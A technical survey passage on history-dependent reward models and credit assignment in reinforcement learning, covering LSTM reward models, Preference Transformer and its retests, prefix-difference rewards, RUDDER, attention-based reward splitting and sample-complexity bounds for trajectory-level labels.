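A good reward model with a memory doesn't help much if the agent has none. Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the corridor and its policy reads only its position. If the policy always goes right from the middle, the robot reaches the chest without the key. If it always goes left, the robot fetches the key, returns to the middle and goes left again, forever. Choosing at random gets the robot to the chest with the key eventually, but wastes moves. The right action depends on whether the robot has the key, so the policy needs that information too.

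Early and colleagues therefore placed the trained reward model between the environment and the agent. At each step, the model reads the state and action, updates its hidden state and computes the reward. It then passes both to the agent, which takes the hidden state as part of its input. The hidden state resets at the start of each attempt. Because the reward now depends only on the agent's current, enlarged state, an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm can be used without changes. Bacchus and colleagues had enlarged the state for the same reason, but they derived the extra information from a written formula.

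The same remedy applies to reward machines. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the machine's exact state to the observation makes a history-dependent task Markovian. When that state is uncertain, *RM-VLM* (2026), a system in which a language model writes the reward machine, gives the policy a probability for each possible state, such as 0.8 for "has key" and 0.2 for "no key yet".

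Early and colleagues tested their three LSTM models by training agents on the rewards each one produced. For comparison, they trained other agents on the true reward, with or without the true hidden state, and scored every agent by the true reward. Agents that had the true reward but no hidden state performed poorly. Among the learned models, the one with the skip connection produced the best agents. On Lunar Lander, agents trained with any of the three models learned to land and stay on the pad. Only those trained with the skip connection reliably learned to take off and hover, even though that model's error per step was only about a fifth lower than that of the LSTM without the connection.

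On Timer and Lunar Lander, these agents outperformed the ones that had the true reward and the true hidden state. Performance was measured by the true reward, so this isn't reward hacking. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden state was easier for the agent to use, and that some errors in the learned reward may have guided it towards the goal. A simpler reason, the scale of the inputs, may also have contributed. The true hidden state is a count that runs up to 100 in Timer and 50 in Lunar Lander, while in the other three tasks its values are no larger than 1. Neural networks often train badly when one input is much larger than the rest, and an LSTM's hidden state always stays between −1 and 1. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned rewards are better than true ones in general.

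### How far the results extend

A program computed the label for each of these trajectories from the true reward function, so the labels were exact and plentiful. Christiano and colleagues, by contrast, had only 700 human comparisons for each simulated robot task. Early and colleagues list three ways human labels would differ: people prefer to give comparisons or coarse ratings, can label only a small share of the trajectories, and make mistakes.

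They tested only the mistakes, by swapping the labels of some trajectories, from none up to half of the data, and retraining the networks. The version with the skip connection usually remained the most accurate. On every measure except the error per step on Timer, at least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the memoryless network with perfect labels. These results are encouraging for random mistakes, such as a slip of the finger, but they don't cover a judge who consistently misjudges one kind of trajectory, because the swapped labels had no such pattern.

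The environments were also small, and none used camera images. Early and colleagues knew beforehand that two numbers could hold the relevant history in every task, so they set the hidden state to that size. A builder working with real judges would have to guess the size. If the memory is too small, it can't hold the relevant history, and a larger one gives the network more ways to fit chance patterns in the data.

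One alternative is to learn a memory with a limited number of distinct states. In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) do this by learning a reward machine from data, without a list of the events that might matter. They search for the hidden triggers that move the machine between states by solving an integer linear programme, an optimisation problem with whole-number variables. They tested the method in simulated household and office worlds. The resulting memory is easier to read than an LSTM's, but it would need many states to track a quantity with many possible values, such as the charge level.

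The Lunar Lander data came from agents trained on the true reward, because random actions were enough to explore the room but not to land a spacecraft. In practice, someone building a reward model has no true reward to train such agents with. Early and colleagues also trained each reward model first, then kept it fixed while training the agent. They suggest alternating between the two in future work, because an agent that improves will produce trajectories unlike those the reward model learned from.

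### Other kinds of labels

Later work does not need an exact return. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that learns from a score given at the end of each attempt, on a scale of several levels. Such a score can reflect the order of events because it covers the whole attempt. *RLAF* (Alinejad, 2025) replaces the human judge with an automaton that describes the task. The automaton generates preferences between trajectories, which are used to train a reward model. This removes the labelling work, but someone has to be able to write down the stages of the task.

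Labels can also cover part of a trajectory. *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) divides a trajectory into bags of consecutive steps and gives each bag one label. Its reward model, a transformer, can use earlier and later steps in a bag to estimate the reward for each step. In tests on four simulated walking and running robots, with bags of 25 to 200 steps, it produced the highest average score of seven methods on each robot. Its lead was largest on the four-legged Ant, where it scored 5,122 and the runner-up scored 2,272. But each label in the main experiments was the plain sum of the simulator's own per-step rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. The results therefore show that the model divides up a total well, but provide little evidence about whether it can track history.

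The same group used labels that are not plain sums in work by Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*. There the model predicts the label for a stretch of steps as

$$\hat{R} = \sum_t w_t \, \hat{r}_t,$$

where the reward $\hat{r}_t$ depends on the steps up to $t$ and the weight $w_t$ depends on the whole stretch. The weights let some moments count more than others. If the simulator's rewards for two steps are 1 and 3, a plain sum gives 4. One of the new labels adds up the squares (10), another squares the sum (16), and a third gives extra weight to the highest reward, which brings the label close to 6 when the extra weight is strong.

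The model outperformed the other methods in most environments, though with only three training runs per setting. When the labels were plain sums, the learned weights stayed near 1. When the labels favoured the highest reward, the weights peaked at the steps that earned it. A model would need to do this to fit human judges who follow the peak-end rule. However, the sum-of-squares labels don't test memory, because a model without memory can fit them exactly by squaring each step's reward. The other two labels are a better test, because a step's contribution depends on the rest of the stretch.

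Tang and colleagues define the agent's policy as depending only on the current state, so the agent doesn't receive the reward model's memory. This probably matters little when a robot is learning to walk, because moving well now is nearly always right, whatever happened before. In the Key task, the robot wouldn't know whether to head for the key or the treasure.

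## Do reward models that read the history do better with real human judgements?

Early and colleagues used a program to compute every training label, whereas Kim and colleagues trained their reward models on people's choices. They reported that their history-reading model, Preference Transformer, did far better than a per-step model. A later retest with a better-tuned per-step model found no overall advantage on the tasks it covered, but it left out the maze tasks, where the advantage had been largest.

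### How Preference Transformer scores a clip

A transformer is a network that uses *attention* to combine information across a sequence. For each item, it computes a weight for each of the other items and takes a weighted average of their contents. Preference Transformer uses attention in two stages.

The first stage is a causal transformer, the kind of network behind GPT language models. "Causal" means that each step can attend only to itself and earlier steps. The network receives the states and actions of a clip in order, and for each step $t$ it produces a list of numbers $x_t$ that summarises the clip up to that step. This list serves the same purpose as the hidden state of an LSTM, but a transformer can access any earlier step directly instead of carrying the information forward step by step.

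The second stage turns each $x_t$ into a reward $\hat{r}_t$, a query $q_t$ and a key $k_t$. The reward is a single number that depends only on the prefix up to $t$. The queries and keys, which are lists of numbers, decide how much each reward counts. Every step compares its query with the keys of all $H$ steps in the clip, including later ones, and divides a total weight of 1 among them. The importance weight $w_t$ is the average share that step $t$ receives:

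$$w_t = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{i=1}^{H} \text{softmax}\big(\langle q_i, k_1 \rangle, \ldots, \langle q_i, k_H \rangle\big)_t.$$

The softmax function turns any list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The score of the clip is the weighted sum of its rewards, and it replaces the plain sum in the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat{r}^1_t}{\exp \sum_t w^1_t \hat{r}^1_t + \exp \sum_t w^2_t \hat{r}^2_t}.$$

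Suppose a walking robot makes good progress for two steps and then falls, with rewards of 2, 2 and −4. In a second clip the robot dawdles, with a reward of −1 at every step. If all steps count equally, the first clip scores 0 and the second −1, and the model predicts a 0.73 probability that a person will prefer the first. If the fall receives a weight of 0.6 and the other two steps 0.2 each, the first clip scores −1.6. The second clip scores −1 whatever its weights are, so the probability drops to 0.35.

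The formula reduces to the usual per-step model, which Christiano and colleagues used, if the reward ignores everything before the current step and every weight is 1. In the network, the weights always add up to 1, so equal weights are each $1/H$ and the score is an average. For clips of equal length this makes no real difference, because the network can output rewards $H$ times as large. Preference Transformer can therefore represent anything a per-step model can, but it won't necessarily learn it from a few hundred labels.

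Once the reward model is trained, the agent receives only $\hat{r}_t$, computed from the most recent $H$ steps. The importance weights help explain the human labels during training but are not used afterwards. Kim and colleagues used clips of 100 steps, or three seconds, so the reward can depend only on the last three seconds. It could not take into account a key that the robot picked up a minute earlier.

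### The first tests

Kim and colleagues labelled pairs of clips themselves because they thought control tasks need judges who know robotics. They gave 100 to 1,000 labels per dataset, and the labelling took at most ten minutes in most cases and one to two hours in the longest. The reward model then assigned a reward to every step in a fixed set of recordings. An algorithm called implicit Q-learning (IQL) learned a policy from these recordings and rewards *offline*, without trying anything out in the simulator.

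The tasks fell into three groups, each with four datasets. In AntMaze, a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze. In the locomotion tasks, a one-legged Hopper or a two-legged Walker has to move forward. In Robosuite, a robot arm lifts a cube or drops a can into a bin. The table gives average scores over eight training runs. For AntMaze and locomotion, a score of 0 matches random actions and 100 matches an expert. For Robosuite, the score is the percentage of successes. The "program" rows come from a second experiment, in which a program replaced the person and always preferred the clip with the larger sum of the benchmark's own per-step rewards.

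| Tasks | Who labelled | Per-step model | LSTM | Preference Transformer | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | people | 20.16 | 24.29 | 49.35 | 58.79 |
| AntMaze | program | 26.31 | 38.97 | 50.00 | 58.79 |
| Locomotion | people | 62.43 | 70.98 | 83.72 | 84.37 |
| Locomotion | program | 79.60 | 85.56 | 80.10 | 84.37 |
| Robosuite | people | 72.81 | 68.69 | 74.66 | 78.56 |
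| Robosuite | program | 77.31 | 73.37 | 77.63 | 78.56 |

With human labels, Preference Transformer had the highest average of the three models in every group. On AntMaze, it scored more than twice as high as the per-step model, which has no memory. On Robosuite, it led the per-step model by less than two points, and the LSTM, which also reads the history, did worse than both.

On AntMaze, Preference Transformer led the per-step model by 29 points when people labelled the clips and by 24 points when a program did, although the program's labels depended only on a sum of per-step rewards. Most of the lead therefore appeared without any history in the judgements. This counts against the explanation that people judge clips by their history and only a model with a memory can follow those judgements. Kim and colleagues suggest that the history helps the network produce rewards that are easier for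 an agent to learn from.

The locomotion results are weaker evidence about people than they first appear, because one dataset accounts for most of the gap between the models. When human labels replaced the program's, the per-step model's average score fell 17 points and Preference Transformer's rose almost 4, leaving them 21 points apart. About 18 of those points came from hopper-medium-replay, which contains recordings of a Hopper that was still learning. The per-step model scored 11.56 there, with a standard deviation of 30 between runs, and Preference Transformer scored 84.54. On both Walker datasets the two models were within two points of each other.

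Kim and colleagues also showed that people and the program often disagree. In one pair, the program preferred an ant that had ended up closer to the goal but was lying on its back. The human judge's instructions were to mark down an ant that had fallen or was heading away from the goal. Such disagreements show that the benchmark's reward leaves out things people care about, but a model may not need the history to capture them. The ant's orientation and velocity are part of its current state, so a per-step model could also learn to penalise a flipped ant.

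A double backflip depends more clearly on history, since the number of turns so far matters. With 300 human labels, a Hopper trained with Preference Transformer learned to do double backflips, but one trained with a per-step model failed. This was a demonstration on a single task, without a table of scores.

### A better-tuned per-step model

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, trained their own per-step model on the labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for locomotion and Robosuite. They tuned the training carefully and used *data augmentation*, which makes extra training examples out of existing ones. They cut a random 64-step stretch from each pair of 100-step clips, at the same position in both, and kept the label. Each pair can yield 37 different shorter pairs.

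The original label may be wrong for a shortened pair, because the person may have reacted to something that was cut. A per-step model still gives each remaining step the same reward. In a history-dependent model, cutting everything before step 30 changes the rewards of the later steps, because those rewards depend on what came before. Hejna and Sadigh therefore consider the method unsuitable for such models.

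On hopper-medium-replay, the per-step model now scored 70.20, up from 11.56 but still below Preference Transformer's 84.54. On hopper-medium-expert, where half of the recordings come from an expert, it scored 103.0, compared with 68.96 for Preference Transformer and 57.75 for the original per-step model. It averaged 87.8 over the four locomotion datasets, four points above Preference Transformer, and 79.7 on Robosuite, five points above. It scored higher than Preference Transformer on five of the eight datasets.

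Both per-step models used the same human labels and the same assumption that people add up independent steps, so that assumption can't explain why the first model did so badly on the Hopper. The original comparison partly measured how well each side had trained its network. The retest doesn't prove that per-step models are better, though. Hejna and Sadigh copied Preference Transformer's scores from the original paper, so only the per-step model got new tuning. Their result on hopper-medium-replay also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 over five runs, compared with 4 over eight runs for Preference Transformer.

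The retest's eight datasets included none from AntMaze, where the original results showed the widest gap. The retest also did not include the double backflip.

The per-step model was only a point of comparison for Hejna and Sadigh, whose own method has no reward network at all. Algorithms such as IQL train a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$, and another, $V(s)$, to estimate it from the state alone. The reward for a step is then implicit in the difference:

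$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. If an action is worth 10, the next state is worth 9 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the reward must be $10 - 8.91 = 1.09$. *Inverse Preference Learning* puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains $Q$ directly on the human labels. The formula can't tell whether all rewards are too high by the same amount, so without a further constraint $Q$ can grow without limit. A penalty on large rewards prevents this. When Hejna and Sadigh removed it, the score on hopper-medium-replay fell from 73.57 to 10.41.

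Using its implied rewards, which are per-step, the method averaged 79.1 on locomotion, below Preference Transformer, and 79.3 on Robosuite, above it. It needed about 279,000 trainable parameters in total, compared with 2.9 million for the system with Preference Transformer.

### When the policy has no memory

Hejna and Sadigh also call it "theoretically inconsistent" to combine Preference Transformer or the LSTM with IQL. Both models produce rewards that depend on the past, but IQL, which trains the policy, assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action.

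In the corridor example, suppose half of the recorded robots that reach the chest have the key. A good history-dependent model gives those robots a reward of 1 and the others 0. If the state contains only the position, IQL is trained on two different rewards for the same state, and $Q$ settles near their average, 0.5. Early and colleagues had avoided this problem by giving the agent the reward model's hidden state.

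Kim and colleagues tried giving the agent some history by adding the reward predicted for the previous step to the state. Preference Transformer's average fell from 49.35 to 37.79 on AntMaze and from 83.72 to 76.91 on locomotion. They suspect the cause was IQL, whose settings had been chosen for states without this added reward. The result is weak evidence about memory in general, because a single number holds little information about the past. In the corridor, the last reward before the chest would probably not show whether the robot had the key.

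Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024) average the rewards on purpose in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, but over the future instead of the past. They assume that a person who has seen how a clip ends will judge its beginning accordingly. In their example, the choice is between a gamble, which turns out well 10% of the time and badly 90% of the time, and a safe action with a neutral result. If the comparisons that people label happen to include more wins than losses, a per-step model tends to credit the gamble itself for the wins. In almost half of 500 training runs, the per-step model gave the gamble a higher reward than the safe action, even though it predicted every label correctly.

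Hindsight Preference Learning first trains a network on the unlabelled recordings to compress the next several steps into a short list of numbers, $z$. The reward model reads the state, the action and $z$, so it can give the gamble one reward when it wins and another when it loses. Before the policy learns, the method averages these rewards over the futures that are likely after each state and action. If the gamble gets 5 for a win and −2 for a loss, its average reward is $0.1 \times 5 + 0.9 \times (-2) = -1.3$, which is below a neutral 0. The policy receives an ordinary per-step reward, so the theoretical objection doesn't apply. But the method would not help with the key, because the missing fact there is in the past.

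### What later comparisons found

Gao and colleagues reran the per-step model and Preference Transformer on the four locomotion datasets, with the same human labels. The per-step model averaged 77.7 and Preference Transformer 80.6, a difference of three points where Kim and colleagues had found 21. Hindsight Preference Learning reached 90.0. On a harder task, in which a simulated hand has to turn a pen, the per-step model scored 14.1 and Preference Transformer 11.2 when the recordings came from people, so reading the past did not help. Hindsight Preference Learning scored 70.9 on the same recordings, apparently because it reads the future.

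In *PrefMMT*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) kept the history-dependent reward but changed the transformer. Their network reads states and actions as two separate sequences, then lets each attend to the other. They trained every model on 100 human labels per task. The tasks included AntMaze and four robot-arm tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, and they collected new labels for the MetaWorld tasks.

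| Comparison | Tasks | Per-step model | Preference Transformer | The paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hejna and Sadigh | Locomotion | 87.8 | 83.7 (copied) | 79.1 |
| Hejna and Sadigh | Robosuite | 79.7 | 74.7 (copied) | 79.3 |
| Gao and colleagues | Locomotion | 77.7 | 80.6 | 90.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Locomotion | 69.5 | 83.0 | 88.3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | AntMaze | 17.3 | 41.1 | 56.4 |
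| Zhao and colleagues | MetaWorld | 63.3 | 62.3 | 73.1 |

Zhao and colleagues found the AntMaze gap again, using a tenth of the labels that Kim and colleagues had used for the large mazes. This is the best support so far for Preference Transformer's advantage on that task. However, memory alone doesn't seem to produce this advantage, since the LSTM scored 9.4, less than the per-step model. When Zhao and colleagues removed either half of their network, its score dropped from 56.4 to about 38, slightly below Preference Transformer, although both reduced versions still read the history.

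Their per-step model may also have been weak. On hopper-medium-replay it scored 29.7, while Gao and colleagues' scored 64.3 and Hejna and Sadigh's scored 70.2. It was trained on fewer labels than the 500 in the original set for that dataset, which may explain part of the difference. Four research groups used the same basic design on this dataset and obtained scores between 12 and 70. That range is wider than the gap between per-step and history-dependent models in any of the task averages. Gao and colleagues note that even a minor choice, such as how to rescale the rewards, can change performance significantly. None of these papers tests a per-step model tuned as carefully as Hejna and Sadigh's on AntMaze, and such a test would be more informative than another new architecture.

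On the MetaWorld tasks, agents trained with the older reward models (the per-step model, the LSTM and Preference Transformer) scored within a point of one another and of agents trained on the benchmark's own reward. In tasks such as opening a drawer, the current positions of the arm and the drawer probably contain most of the information a reward model needs.

### Why per-step rewards persist

Another response to the dispute is to accept a per-step reward and make the policy less sensitive to its mistakes. In 2025, Tu, Sun and colleagues did this in *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* by having the policy, rather than the reward model, read trajectories. They were concerned that an offline algorithm can stitch pieces of different recordings into a route that nobody took. Suppose the best recorded route from some starting point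 has a true return of 4. A stitched route would earn 1 on its first step and 2 on its second, for a true return of 3, but the reward model estimates 1.5 and 3. The stitched route then appears to be worth 4.5, so the algorithm chooses it over the better one.

To prevent this, Tu and colleagues use a Decision Transformer as the policy. This network takes the recent states and actions and the return still to be collected as input, and learns to imitate what the recorded agents did when their return was high. It therefore tends to stay close to routes in the data. A second training term favours actions with a high $Q$, and its influence grows during training, so some stitching becomes possible later. To compute the rewards, the method normalises the outputs of several per-step networks and then averages them.

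Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, also add up discounted per-step rewards before applying the Bradley–Terry formula. The new element of their model is its labels, which people create by comparing two drives by a simulated off-road robot and ticking the reasons for their choice, such as "safe clearance" or "smoothness". The network learns to predict these reasons from an average over all the steps of the preferred drive. That average does not depend on the order of the steps.

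The likely reasons for staying with per-step rewards are practical. During policy training, the reward model's output is added to the simulator's reward at every step. A small network that reads only the current step can compute this output immediately, and the policy needs no memory to learn from it. The set of 350 human comparisons is also small for training a large transformer. The inputs already include the robot's progress, its distance to the goal and its smallest distance to an obstacle, which cover much of what the judges were asked about. Robots trained with the added human reward reached the goal in 77.5% of attempts, up from 67.5% with the simulator's reward alone.

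## How does one score for a whole trajectory guide each step?

A learning algorithm can use a per-step reward to make one action more or less likely, but a trajectory score covers all the actions together. Suppose a robot takes 100 steps to clear a table and receives a single score of 0.6. One step may have toppled a cup, a few may have saved the attempt, and most may have made no difference. *Credit assignment* means working out how much each step contributed to the score.

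Language models have the same problem on a larger scale. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it. A model's solution to a hard competition problem can be more than 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Agents that browse the web or write software take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-engineering set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Often the only feedback is whether the task succeeded.

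### Giving every step the same credit

The simplest method leaves the score undivided. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models, the model attempts the same task several times. Every token in attempt $i$, which has score $R_i$, then receives the credit

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If 4 of 16 attempts succeed, each token in a successful attempt gets about 1.7 and each token in a failed one about −0.6. The method needs no step labels or extra network. But if all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from them. *Klear-AgentForge*, a 2025 project on training agents to use tools, added rewards for single turns because so few attempts succeeded.

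As with preference labels for whole clips, the errors average out over many attempts, but equal credit is very noisy. Suppose each of the robot's 100 steps earns a point with probability one half, independently of the others, and the score is the total. Getting step 7 right raises the score by 1, while luck in the other 99 steps moves it by about 5 points in either direction. A researcher would need about 400 attempts to estimate the effect of step 7 with a standard error of half a point. A separate label for step 7 would show whether it earned its point in a single attempt. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) points out that equal credit also rewards mistakes that happen not to matter, since a solution with a faulty step still earns full credit if its final answer is correct.

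Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older algorithm still in wide use, reduces the noise with a second network called the critic. The critic estimates the final score from the attempt so far, and each step receives credit according to how the estimate changes after it. However, the critic has to learn from the same sparse scores.

### Rewarding the change in the score

Early and colleagues rewarded each step with the change in their LSTM's running score. A trainer can do the same with any reward model that can score unfinished attempts. Suppose the score is 0.1 before the robot moves, and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.9 after its first three steps. The rewards are then 0.2, −0.1 and 0.7. They add up to 0.8, the final score minus the starting score, because each score in between is added once and subtracted once. If the 0.3 was a mistake and should have been 0.2, the first step receives 0.1 too much and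 the second 0.1 too little, but the total stays the same.

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) shows that each intermediate score should ideally equal the average final score of attempts that continue from that point. Each step's reward is the change in this score. Future changes then average zero, so the immediate reward already contains the step's whole expected effect. If picking up a key raises the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.9, that step earns 0.7 at once, and opening the chest later earns only the remaining 0.1. This matters most when rewards arrive late. *RUDDER* proves that temporal-difference learning, which corrects its estimates one step at a time, needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with the delay.

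Early and colleagues' LSTM gave poor rewards for single steps because it had trained only on final scores. Reward models for language models usually have the same weakness, since they train on complete answers. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, used such a model anyway. They applied it after every token and paid the difference,

$$\tilde{r}_t = R(x, y_{\le t}) - R(x, y_{\le t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y_{\le t}$ the answer up to token $t$. (DeepMind's household agent also learned from such differences, but its reward model had trained on prefixes.)

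Li and colleagues compared this reward with the usual one at the end of the answer, using PPO with both. They had GPT-4 judge each trained model's answers against its answers before reinforcement learning. For LLaMA, an early open model, switching from the end-of-answer reward to prefix differences raised the share of wins from 33.5% to 59.5% and cut losses from 31.5% to 20.5%. For two newer models, wins and losses both rose by five to seven percentage points, so the margin between them barely changed. The reward model's scores improved for all three, but training was meant to raise those scores.

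In another test, Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and corrected the total at the last token. The model still did better than it did with a reward only at the end. Credit apparently doesn't have to be accurate at every token to be useful, as long as the total is right.

### How far this resembles reward shaping

*Potential-based shaping* is an older technique for giving an agent earlier feedback. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to every state and adds

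$$F(s, s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the ordinary reward whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$. Without discounting, the additions over an attempt sum to the last potential minus the first. If the potential is always zero at the end, the sum depends only on the starting state. No policy gains an advantage, and the best policy stays the best.

Prefix differences cancel in the same way, but they replace the original reward instead of adding to it. A badly chosen shaping potential may slow learning, but it doesn't change the goal. With prefix differences, the final prefix score becomes the goal, so if the model gives 0.9 to a table with a broken cup, the agent will learn to break cups. Replacing the reward also has an advantage over shaping. Arjona-Medina and colleagues note that shaping leaves the delayed reward where it was, so learning can remain exponentially slow.

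Plain differences and the shaping formula also handle discounting differently. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and a robot moves a cup onto a shelf and back, so that the score goes from 0.2 to 0.6 and back to 0.2. Plain differences give a total discounted reward of $0.4 - 0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.04$, even though the cup ends where it started, and the robot can repeat the motion to collect more. The shaping formula removes this gain by multiplying the new potential by $\gamma$.

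A potential depends only on the current state, while a prefix score can also depend on everything before it. This difference doesn't matter for a language model, because its state is the whole text so far. If a robot's state is only its position, the total reward for each attempt is still correct, but the same move from the same position can earn different rewards. Algorithms that assume per-step rewards then have the problem that Hejna and Sadigh described for Preference Transformer.

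### Dividing the score by memory or attention

RUDDER trains an LSTM to predict the return of a complete attempt, then measures how much each step contributed to the prediction. Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered three ways to do this and preferred the difference between consecutive predictions. Using this difference requires the network to predict the final return at every step, so its intermediate scores are trained, unlike those in *RED*. The other two measures use information from later in the attempt and tend to produce noisier rewards.

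A model can predict the return accurately and still assign credit badly. If the corridor robot's state includes a flag for the key, an LSTM can predict the return from the flag in the final state alone. The step on which the robot picked up the key then gets no credit, although the treasure depended on it. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this the "explaining away" problem. In their tests, RUDDER learned artificial tasks with delayed rewards much faster than standard methods, and it improved PPO's scores on Atari games, mostly where rewards came late.

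Transformers already compute how much attention to pay to each token, which gives another way to divide the score. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divided the score in proportion to the attention weights from the reward model's last layer. If an answer of three tokens scores 2 and the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the tokens receive 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4. This adds almost no computation, because the reward model computes the weights anyway.

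Chan and colleagues prove that the best policy stays the same by treating the shares as potential-based shaping. But their potential uses the score and weights of the finished answer, which doesn't yet exist when the model chooses a token. A simpler justification is that the weights add up to 1, so every answer receives a total proportional to its original score when there is no discounting.

The experiments compared the method with giving the reward at the end of the trajectory and with dividing the score evenly among the steps. The table shows the average reward during training.

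| Task | Reward at the end | Equal shares | Shares by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 |
| Summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 |

On dialogue, dividing the reward equally among tokens produced most of the gain, even though equal shares contain no information about which tokens mattered. When Chan and colleagues forced the film reviews to be longer, training often collapsed if the reward came only at the end, but remained stable with both ways of spreading it. Part of the benefit therefore comes from frequent feedback rather than from finding the right tokens.

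Attention weights are also never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the total. If an answer scores −2, even a good sentence in it is penalized, and may be penalized the most if the network attended to it. Li and colleagues found that dividing the reward by attention did worse in most of their tests than giving it all at the end. On question answering with LLaMA, dividing by attention gave an average reward of −0.43, compared with 1.46 for ordinary PPO and 3.48 for prefix differences. They were testing a rival to their own method, but the result fits the objection that attention shows how much weight the network gave a token, not whether the token helped.

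*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) uses attention more cautiously. The attention weights come from a network that predicts future states, and they only bias the reward model towards assigning more of the return to important steps. The loss still includes the human preferences.

### Collecting labels for single steps

The most direct solution is *process supervision*, which labels each step. The reward still isn't Markovian, because whether a line of algebra is right can depend on what the solver assumed three lines earlier.

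Labels take work to produce. Klear-AgentForge assigns them with a rule instead of people. A turn earns 1 if the agent's tool call has the correct format and exactly matches a reference call, including every parameter. Somebody still has to supply the reference, and a different call that would also have worked earns nothing.

A builder can also estimate a step's value by experiment. From the same starting point, the agent takes the original step in several runs and an alternative in several others, continuing each run to the end. The step's credit is the difference between the two average scores. With eight runs for each option, a 100-step attempt requires 1,600 partial attempts. Zhang shows that the estimate is unbiased if each pair of runs starts from the same restored state and continues under the same conditions. For an agent, this means restoring the files, web pages and databases it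 was working with, because feeding the same text back to the model doesn't restore a deleted file.

Records alone may not show whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang gives an abstract example, which can be pictured as an agent whose choice between two tools happens to correlate with a fact missing from the log. Every recorded attempt succeeds. Tool A could always work while tool B works only in the cases where the agent chose it, or the reverse could be true. The log would look the same either way, so no method can determine from it which tool is better.

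Many builders therefore estimate step scores with a critic or a judging model, but these estimates can conflict with the trajectory's outcome. *RSPO* (2026) names this inconsistency as a weakness of methods that train on step rewards. One way to reduce the problem is to keep step scores out of the reward. *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses them only to choose the points from which the agent makes further attempts, and trains on the outcome alone.

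### The statistical price of one label

How much does a learner lose if it sees only one label per attempt? Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, answer this for learning from a fixed set of $n$ recorded attempts. Each attempt has $H$ steps, each step has a hidden reward between 0 and 1, and the label equals the sum of those rewards on average. Their algorithm fits per-step rewards whose sums match the labels, then chooses a policy cautiously, assuming low values where the data are thin. Apart from constants, logarithmic factors and errors that vanish under ideal conditions, its return falls short of the best policy's by at most

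$$H^2 \sqrt{\frac{C}{n}}.$$

Here $C$ measures how well the recordings cover the best policy. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often that policy takes the action in that state to how often the recorded agent did.

Ren and Xie also prove a matching lower bound: for some problems with $C \le 2$, no algorithm can do better than a constant times $H^2/\sqrt{n}$. A learner therefore needs on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ attempts to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. When every step has a reward label, the known lower bound is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. Having only one label per attempt thus raises the lower bound by a factor of $H$, or about 100 for a 100-step task if constants are ignored. Exploration can't explain the difference, because each step in the hard problems offers only two actions, whose consequences are certain.

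The growth with $H$ is less severe than it looks because the return itself can grow with $H$. If the permitted error is a fixed percentage of the maximum return, the number of attempts grows with $H^2$ for trajectory labels and $H$ for step labels. Step supervision needs fewer attempts but not necessarily fewer labels, because each attempt needs $H$ of them. Its $H^3$ attempts therefore require $H^4$ labels, the same order as trajectory supervision. The lower bound is a worst case that permits very noisy judges. For example, an attempt worth 50 points out of 100 could receive a label of 0 or 100 at random.

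When the feedback is preferences between whole attempts instead of numerical scores, the bound still depends on $H^2$ and $\sqrt{C/n}$ in the same way, but is multiplied by constants from the Bradley–Terry model. Those constants depend on the range of possible returns, so they may also get worse for long tasks.

All this assumes that the return is a sum of per-step rewards. Ren and Xie prove that if an attempt counts only when every step succeeds, the number of recorded attempts needed can grow like $2^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. Such a task resembles a lock with $H$ two-position dials. One attempt would reveal the whole combination if each correct dial clicked, but when the lock only opens or stays shut, almost every attempt fails, and a failure gives hardly any information about which dial was wrong. For 20 steps, their bound implies that getting within one eighth of the best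 success rate takes more than 260,000 attempts.

Many real checks have this form, such as requiring a program to pass every test. Agents can still learn from them because they usually start from a model that succeeds fairly often, and they collect new attempts as they improve. The theorem doesn't account for either advantage. Ren and Xie also identify conditions under which the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with $H$. The main condition is that different step rewards must produce noticeably different trajectory scores. The lock violates this condition.

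### Experiments with language-model agents

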